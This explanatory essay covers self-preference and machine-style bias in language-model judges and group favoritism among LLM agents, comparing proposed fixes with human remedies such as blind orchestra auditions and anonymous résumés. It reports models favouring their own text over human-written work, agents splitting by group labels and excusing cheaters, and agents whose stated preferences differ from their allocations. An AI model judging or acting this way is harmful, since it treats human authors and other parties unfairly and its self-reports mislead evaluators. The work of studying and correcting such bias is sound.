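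This would remove the disadvantage of writing in a human style by removing human writing from the comparison, so the measured bias against human text would be zero by definition. An applicant who wrote her own summary would depend on a model to represent her correctly. Rewriting would probably change machine-written summaries less, so most of the errors it introduced would affect people who had written their own.

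Researchers can change how easily people read a text without altering what it says. If essays in neat handwriting get better marks, a school can type them all in the same font. A model's perplexity, however, depends on the words and their context, so to make a human text more predictable to a given model, someone has to change its words or add context before them.

Rewriting is therefore better suited to checking whether an answer is correct, where the wording matters little and can change as long as the meaning stays the same. It is less suited to judging a story or an applicant's ability to write, because the wording is part of what should be judged. Small changes to the machine text, like Mahbub and Feng's synonyms, at least leave the human author's words alone.

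### Outvoting a biased judge

Xu and colleagues also combined each large model with two small Llama models that had shown little self-preference, and took the majority vote. This reduced the bias more than the instruction did, but much of the reduction could have come from adding noise.

Suppose the two extra judges had tossed coins. If the large model picks its own summary with probability *p*, the panel picks it when both coins favor it, which happens a quarter of the time, or when the coins disagree and the large model decides:

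chance that the panel picks it = 0.25 + 0.5 × p

A model with a bias of 82 points picks its own summary 91% of the time. With two coins, the panel would pick it 70.5% of the time, a bias of 41 points. Coin tosses halve any bias in this way. This is how they compare with Xu and colleagues' panels, in percentage points:

| Large model | Bias alone | Bias in the panel | Bias expected with two coin tosses |
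| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 29 | 36 |

The comparison is rough because the measured biases include controls for quality. The small models reduced the bias by more than coin flips would have. But coin flips would also halve a large model's preference for summaries that really are better. Xu and colleagues did not report whether the panel chose better summaries, so the lower bias doesn't show that its decisions improved.

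A panel of stronger judges should lose less accuracy, but its members need to have different biases. The other models can outvote each one that favors only its own writing, but adding more models won't help if they all favor machine-written text. The five models that compared product descriptions all favored GPT-4's versions, so a majority vote among them would have kept that preference. To correct it, the panel would need to include people or models with different biases.

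Awuni and colleagues compared judge panels that had different mixes of model families to one that gave all four families equal weight. The mix changed 18.5% of the outcomes. Equal weights prevent one family from dominating the panel, but they don't correct a preference that all the families share.

### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Researchers can measure a model's bias far more thoroughly than a person's. They can have the same model judge thousands of pairs, show it each pair in both orders, and restart it each time so that earlier judgments don't affect later ones. A person remembers earlier judgments and gets tired. Researchers could then correct the model's scores for the bias, without the model having to detect it or adjust for it.

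Chen and colleagues estimated how much a judge overrates its own answers by comparing its verdicts with those of three stronger models:

bias = share of pairs the judge awards itself − share the reference models award it

Whether a judge looks biased depends on whose verdicts its own are compared with. In comparisons between Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen awarded itself 52.3%, while the reference models awarded it 54.5% and Llama awarded it 50.0%. Qwen therefore underrated its own answers by 2.2 points relative to the reference models, though it might seem to favor itself slightly if compared only with Llama.

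The reference can also be wrong. On a sample of 100 questions, the three models agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. If these models and the judge all prefer machine style, the subtraction will not remove that preference.

Awuni and colleagues found that a poor measure of bias can lead to too much correction for one model family and too little for another. One measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for others, put the bias at 16 percentage points for Qwen and about zero for Yi. Differences in quality skewed these estimates, because Qwen's answers were the best on average and Yi's were the worst. When the researchers instead compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, the bias was 7.6 points for both. Subtracting the first estimate would have penalized Qwen's answers about twice as much as needed and left Yi's bias in place.

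Subtracting a judge's average bias can make the ranking of models fairer without fixing individual decisions. If a judge wrongly chooses its own answer in ten of 100 pairs and wrongly rejects it in four, subtracting the average bias of six points gives the right number of wins but doesn't identify any of the 14 mistakes. A fairer average therefore does little for a job applicant whose résumé the judge has misjudged.

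Wataoka and colleagues suggested a more targeted correction for panels, which gives a judge less weight on texts that are much more predictable to it than to the other judges. This addresses familiarity directly and needs no authorship labels. However, it works well only if researchers can tell how much of the judge's preference comes from predictability and how much from quality.

Suppose each unit of predictability adds half a point to a judge's score through bias, and more predictable answers are also better by half a point per unit. Someone who can't measure quality separately will find that scores rise by a full point per unit. Subtracting that full point would remove the bias, but it would also remove the half point that reflects quality. Preference training makes this link between predictability and quality likely, because it can teach a model to write the kind of answer that graders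 like.

### Changing the judge itself

Developers can also change the model. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on the same conversations, and these showed less self-preference than the companies' own versions, possibly because they had developed similar preferences. A shared preference for machine style would not help a human author competing with either model.

A more direct method is *activation steering*, in which researchers add a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. If they could find a pattern that represented only familiarity, they could reduce familiarity's influence on the model without changing the text. People have no close equivalent, because nobody can directly reduce a reader's feeling of ease.

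So far, steering has been less precise than that. Mahbub and Feng describe an experiment by Dani Roytburg and colleagues in which steering reversed about half of the decisions in which a judge had rightly preferred its own answer. A judge that rejects its own good answers is overcorrecting, much like the students who judged against the trait after a reminder. Tests of these methods should therefore include many cases in which the judge's own answer is better.

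## Reducing group favoritism in people and in models

Hiding group labels has stopped teams of language-model agents from splitting along group lines, but it can't remove a preference for machine style. Psychologists have tried to reduce favoritism in people by giving rivals a shared identity, bringing groups together, changing social norms and training people to be less biased. Most of these methods depend on a particular explanation of favoritism, and some of those explanations fit models poorly.

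### Auditions behind a screen

In the 1970s and 1980s, most major US orchestras began auditioning musicians behind a screen. Some laid carpet to muffle footsteps that might reveal a candidate's sex. The jury rated numbered performances, and only the personnel manager could match the numbers to names. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) used audition records from eight orchestras to test whether the screen helped women.

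At first glance, it had not. Women's success rate was 2.2 percentage points below men's in completely blind auditions and 0.6 points above it in the others. Goldin and Rouse suspected that the screen had attracted more women who were less qualified, though they couldn't show this directly. They therefore looked at musicians who had played the same kind of round both with and without a screen. These are the shares who advanced, or who won in the case of finals:

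| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary, no semifinal afterwards | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Preliminary, semifinal afterwards | 20.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |

Women did better behind the screen in every round except the semifinal, where they did much worse. Some of these groups are tiny. In the finals, women won four of 17 attempts with a screen and two of 23 without one.

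After controlling for year, instrument and other factors, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen improved a woman's chances relative to a man's by 11 percentage points in preliminaries without a semifinal and by 33 points in finals. Their standard errors imply 95% intervals of about −2 to 24 points for those preliminaries and −2 to 69 points for finals. Across all auditions, the estimated effect on being hired was about one point and was not statistically significant.

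The study became famous for a claim in the abstract of its 1997 version that the screen increased a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%. According to Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*, the statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out where this number came from and objected to publicizing estimates with such large standard errors. The number may come from the rise from 19.3% to 28.6% in the table, an increase of about half. Claudia Goldin told The Japan Times, in *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), that the figure applied only to certain stages and came from people who had auditioned both with and without the screen.

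Jonatan Pallesen's critique, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, points out that only one of eight tests in the main analysis was statistically significant at the usual threshold. That result is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction is strict, but the critics are right that the study is weak evidence for a large effect. Its intervals include both no benefit and a very large one, so it is also weak evidence that the screen did nothing.

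Newer evidence suggests that seeing the musician does affect juries. Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, collected records of 322 competitions at 13 French orchestras and analyzed 1,339 performances. When juries could see the musicians, they tended to choose whichever sex was more common on the instrument, but when a screen hid the musicians, the less common sex was more likely to advance.

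This looks more like a belief about who plays the trombone well than favoritism toward the jurors' own group. A screen can still correct it, because it blocks any bias that depends on seeing the candidate, whether the cause is loyalty, a stereotype or a famous name. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) reports that blind auditions also led orchestras to hire more Asian musicians. When reviewers of Hubble Space Telescope proposals stopped seeing applicants' names, researchers from less famous institutions got more observing time.

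### When anonymity hurts the minority

Hiding identity also prevents any bias in a minority's favor. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a French program in which the public employment service randomly gave hiring firms either anonymous résumés or ones with names. Firms that got anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

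Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. Participation was voluntary, and the firms that took part may already have treated minority candidates well. Employers may also make allowances when they know a candidate belongs to a minority. For example, they might excuse a long gap between jobs if they think discrimination caused it. When the name is hidden, they would count the gap fully against the candidate.

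This trial's result may not apply generally, mainly because the firms least willing to hire minorities may have refused to join. Anonymous résumés might have helped minority applicants at those firms. But an Australian trial had a similar result. More than 2,000 public-service managers shortlisted fewer women when résumés hid the applicants' sex. Many senior managers had apparently been favoring women slightly to make up for past discrimination. *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, IZA's review of trials in four European countries, concludes that anonymity can remove some barriers to hiring but cannot prevent all discrimination.

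### Hiding labels from models

As with people, if a label alone changes a model's judgment, removing the label should undo the change, even if the model has no theory of group loyalty. In Del Giudice and colleagues' games, clusters formed in all 24 versions with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 versions without them.

Hiding the labels also improved the teams' results. In teams of 12, truthful labels reduced the success rate by 14% in the leader election and by 39% in the removal game. Labeled teams in the two games generated 1.5 to 2.2 times as much text per success as unlabeled teams, including the text from failed runs. Neutral labels are not a substitute for hiding labels, because agents also split along color names.

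Del Giudice and colleagues suggest that the program coordinating the agents, like the personnel manager in a blind audition, should keep a record of which model is which, while the agents see only the abilities relevant to the task. They also describe an experiment by Hyeong Kyu Choi and others in which models debating each other weighed their own earlier answers differently from their peers' answers. Removing the labels that showed who gave each answer reduced this bias.

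Some tasks make authorship hard to hide. When a model revises its own draft, the instructions usually identify the draft as its own. A developer could present the draft as anonymous, but Chae and colleagues caution that it is still unclear whether withholding authorship reliably prevents bias across different kinds of evaluation.

Individual names can also reveal group membership, so hiding the labels in Chen's experiment worked in most models only when the partners also had new names. But new names prevent an agent from rewarding a reliable partner or avoiding one that has cheated it, which is a drawback in any system that depends on reputation.

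Like the footsteps on the stage, a text's style can reveal its source even when labels are hidden. The product descriptions and résumé summaries had no author labels, so hiding labels could not have helped the people who wrote them. Elsewhere, hiding labels might even hurt human writers, because an "AI" label can offset some of a model's preference for machine style. Removing the label would then remove a bias that had been helping one side, as in the French trial.

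### One larger group

Another approach keeps the groups visible but gives their members something in common. In a 1989 experiment, Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and colleagues formed pairs of three-person groups and brought each pair together for a joint discussion. They varied the seating and group names to make the six people feel like two groups, one group or six individuals.

People who felt like one group showed less favoritism than people who still felt like two, mainly because they came to like the former outsiders more. Treating everyone as an individual also reduced favoritism, but mainly because people came to like their former group less. These results support the idea that people favor whoever they currently think of as "us", which is close to the social identity account.

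The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In a later study by Jason Nier, Gaertner and colleagues, interviewers approached White fans before a university football game. The fans agreed more often to be interviewed by a Black interviewer who wore their team's colors than by one who wore the opponent's.

A shared identity can also create new disputes. Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel argued in 1999 that people tend to treat their own group as the model for the larger one. After two companies merge, for example, engineers from one might regard their own habits as the company's real culture and their new colleagues' habits as mistakes. A larger group also has outsiders, so its members may just favor each other over those outsiders instead.

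For models, the nearest counterpart would be to tell an agent that humans and AIs belong to one team. Neither Del Giudice and colleagues nor Chen tested this. Chen used the word "team" only as another name for each separate group, and that wording strengthened favoritism in some models.

Del Giudice and colleagues' games offer indirect evidence that a common goal isn't enough to prevent group favoritism, since visible labels divided teams of agents whose members all succeeded or failed together. These agents had no common name, whereas Gaertner and colleagues' participants had a common name and mixed seating as well as a shared interest.

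A new label that covers both groups might work better, because agents take on new group labels easily. After Chen moved agents to another group, gpt-5.6-terra gave strangers with its new group's label 9.8 points more, out of ten, than strangers with its old group's label. Agents might also adopt a shared label, which would require only a learned rule that teammates deserve equal treatment, not attachment to the group.

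Researchers could test whether a shared label reduces favoritism by asking a Blue agent to choose between a Blue and a Gold partner. One prompt would mention only the colors. A second would add that both groups belong to the same project team. A third would mention the project without calling it a team, to check whether any extra sentence weakens the effect of the color labels. They could then repeat the test with "human" and "AI" in place of the colors. Including a partner from outside the project would show whether the favoritism had disappeared or shifted to members of the project team.

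### Contact between groups

Contact with outsiders is supposed to reduce prejudice by helping people learn about them, worry about them less and befriend some of them. Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Roni Porat and colleagues reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice, published from 2007 to 2019, in *Prejudice Reduction: Progress and Challenges* (2021). About three quarters tested brief, inexpensive interventions whose long-term effects are unclear. The reviewers also found signs that journals were more likely to publish successful experiments than unsuccessful ones.

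In one of the stronger experiments on contact between groups, Salma Mousa randomly added either Muslim players or additional Christian players to amateur football teams of Iraqi Christians displaced by the Islamic State. Christians with Muslim teammates were later more likely to train with Muslims and to vote for a Muslim player from another team for a sportsmanship award. But they were not clearly more willing to mix with Muslim strangers outside the league, whether by visiting a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or by attending a mixed social event.

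A model that keeps no memory between conversations cannot build such relationships. A log gives an agent a temporary substitute, but Chen's results show a similar limit. After agents changed groups, five of the models kept favoring familiar members of their old group who had treated them well, but still judged strangers from that group by the label. Their experience of generous individuals did not lead them to treat the whole group better.

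This comparison covers only a small part of what contact does for people, since the experiment didn't measure friendship or reduced anxiety. A closer test would give agents a log of good cooperation with several outsiders, then introduce a stranger labeled as a member of the outsiders' group. The log would have to leave out how outsiders treated one another, because agents could otherwise be copying a group norm.

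Remedies that work through self-esteem are even harder to transfer to models. If people favor their group to feel better about themselves, giving them another source of self-worth should reduce the favoritism. A prompt can describe a model as competent and valued, but this changes how the model is described and may not satisfy any need. If favoritism then fell, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might just associate secure people with fairness.

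### Norms and fair histories

People may treat outsiders better when they think their community expects it, even if their private opinions stay the same. Paluck tested this in Rwanda by having some communities listen for a year to a radio soap opera about reconciliation and others to one about health. Listeners to the reconciliation program changed their views of what was normal in their community, for example about marriage between groups, and some of their behavior, but their personal beliefs changed little.

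This experiment's main weakness is that it assigned whole communities to the programs, and there were few communities. People also listened in groups and discussed what they heard, so the discussions may have mattered as much as the story. But the result fits the finding from minimal-group research that reminders of equality reduce favoritism.

This explanation also fits models best. Chen's agents showed almost no favoritism after a scripted history of even splits, so it seems a developer could make agents fairer by showing them fair behavior.

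The candidates in that test, however, had no visible labels, and agents with neither labels nor a history have little reason to favor anyone. The result shows that a fair history doesn't create favoritism. To find out whether it removes the effect of a label, researchers would need to compare labeled candidates with and without a fair history. They could also add fair rounds to the end of a log in which each group favored itself, since a remedy will often have to work after favoritism has begun.

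A group's comments about its members can also change how agents treat them. When the log showed the rest of the group excusing a member who had cheated, the share of agents that gave up a point to disavow the cheater fell by 56 to 81 percentage points in three models. Letting agents comment on one another's conduct might therefore spread tolerance of cheating as easily as fairness.

An invented history in which every partner acts fairly would mislead an agent whose real partners do not. Stating the even-split rule openly, or starting a society with agents that do split evenly, would avoid this. The scripted histories don't show whether a stated rule has as much influence as observed behavior.

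### Training people and models to be less biased

Much bias training assumes that favoritism comes from mental associations, such as a link between a group and danger, and that weakening these associations will change behavior. In 2016, Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine brief interventions on 6,321 people. In one, people imagined an attack by a White man and a rescue by a Black man. All nine immediately reduced a preference for White people on a reaction-time test, but none of the effects lasted more than several hours to several days.

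In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies of attempts to change implicit measures. The changes were usually small, and they did not explain changes in behavior. Most of the studies used a single short session, so the results are weak evidence about longer programs. They do show that a better score on a reaction-time test is poor evidence that someone will treat people more fairly.

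A correction made through training can last longer in a model than in a person, because it affects every later conversation. Hu and colleagues' results from filtering partisan posts suggest that associations in the training text affect at least how a model completes sentences.

Measures can fail to match behavior in models too. In one of Chen's tests, a rival group excluded and robbed an agent's group for five rounds while a third group stayed neutral. None of the agents from gpt-4.1 or gpt-6-astra said that they would leave their group, but all of them left when Chen let them do so by giving up three of their ten points. The offer alone doesn't explain this, because agents from most models never gave up points to leave without the persecution.

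In another test, most agents from gpt-5.2, gpt-5.6-terra and o4-mini stated a preference for their old group after moving to a new one, but they gave their points to the new group. Training a model to describe itself as impartial could therefore improve its questionnaire answers without changing how it divides resources. Researchers should measure the decisions that the training is meant to improve. Some of these tests should include a biased history, because gpt-6-astra appeared impartial until it was given one.

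### Costs and other information

Agents that have no history also show less favoritism when they have to give up points to favor a candidate. In Chen's test of the prompt's wording, the option to keep points eliminated the decisions that gave all ten points to one candidate.

The size of the sum did not seem to matter, since favoritism in gpt-4.1-mini was about the same proportion of the total whether agents divided 4 coins or 100. The option to keep coins may have worked as a hint that the task was about money rather than loyalty. A cost also did little to reduce favoritism that agents had learned from a history, and there is no obvious way to add one when a judge chooses between two résumés.

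Information that gives agents another reason for their choice may be more widely useful. After ten rounds, gpt-4.1-mini favored its own group by 6.7 points when Chen's prompts hid each agent's wealth and by 4.0 points when they showed it. Chen reports that showing wealth made agents' choices less tribal even when everyone had the same amount. In a hiring task, a clear list of job requirements might similarly draw attention away from the author label, but the wealth experiment doesn't show that it would.

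### Detecting a penalty on AI-labeled work

A correction can overshoot and make a judge penalize work for being labeled "AI". The risk is greater because many models already penalize work with that label. Suppose machine style adds 0.3 points to a text's score and a truthful "AI" label subtracts 0.2, giving the text an unfair advantage of 0.1 points. A developer who measured the style effect on unlabeled texts might subtract the full 0.3 from every text labeled "AI", leaving machine-written work at a 0.2-point disadvantage.

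An evaluator can avoid this mistake by measuring the bias with the same labels that the judge will see in use. Chae and colleagues' design provides a way to do it, because each judge scored the same items with and without labels. For any label:

label effect = score with the label − score of the same text without it

The evaluator would calculate this effect for the labels "human" and "AI" before and after the correction. If the "AI" effect changes from positive to negative, the correction was too strong. If it was already negative and becomes more negative, the correction was for a bias in favor of the label that didn't exist. The evaluator needs the "human" effect as well because a judge might leave the scores of AI-labeled work unchanged and raise those of human-labeled work, which would change a ranking in the same way as lowering the scores of AI-labeled work.

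A judge may guess who wrote an unlabeled text, so the unlabeled score is not a perfectly neutral baseline. Asking the judge to guess the author in a separate conversation would help identify these cases. The evaluator should also swap the labels on the same texts, so that a difference in quality isn't mistaken for an effect of the label.

Questions with known answers provide a stricter check. The evaluator could present the same correct answer under both labels, each time beside the same wrong answer. A fair judge would choose the correct answer equally often under either label. A judge that rejects it more often when it is labeled "AI" is penalizing the label, even if its overall choices between humans and machines are balanced.
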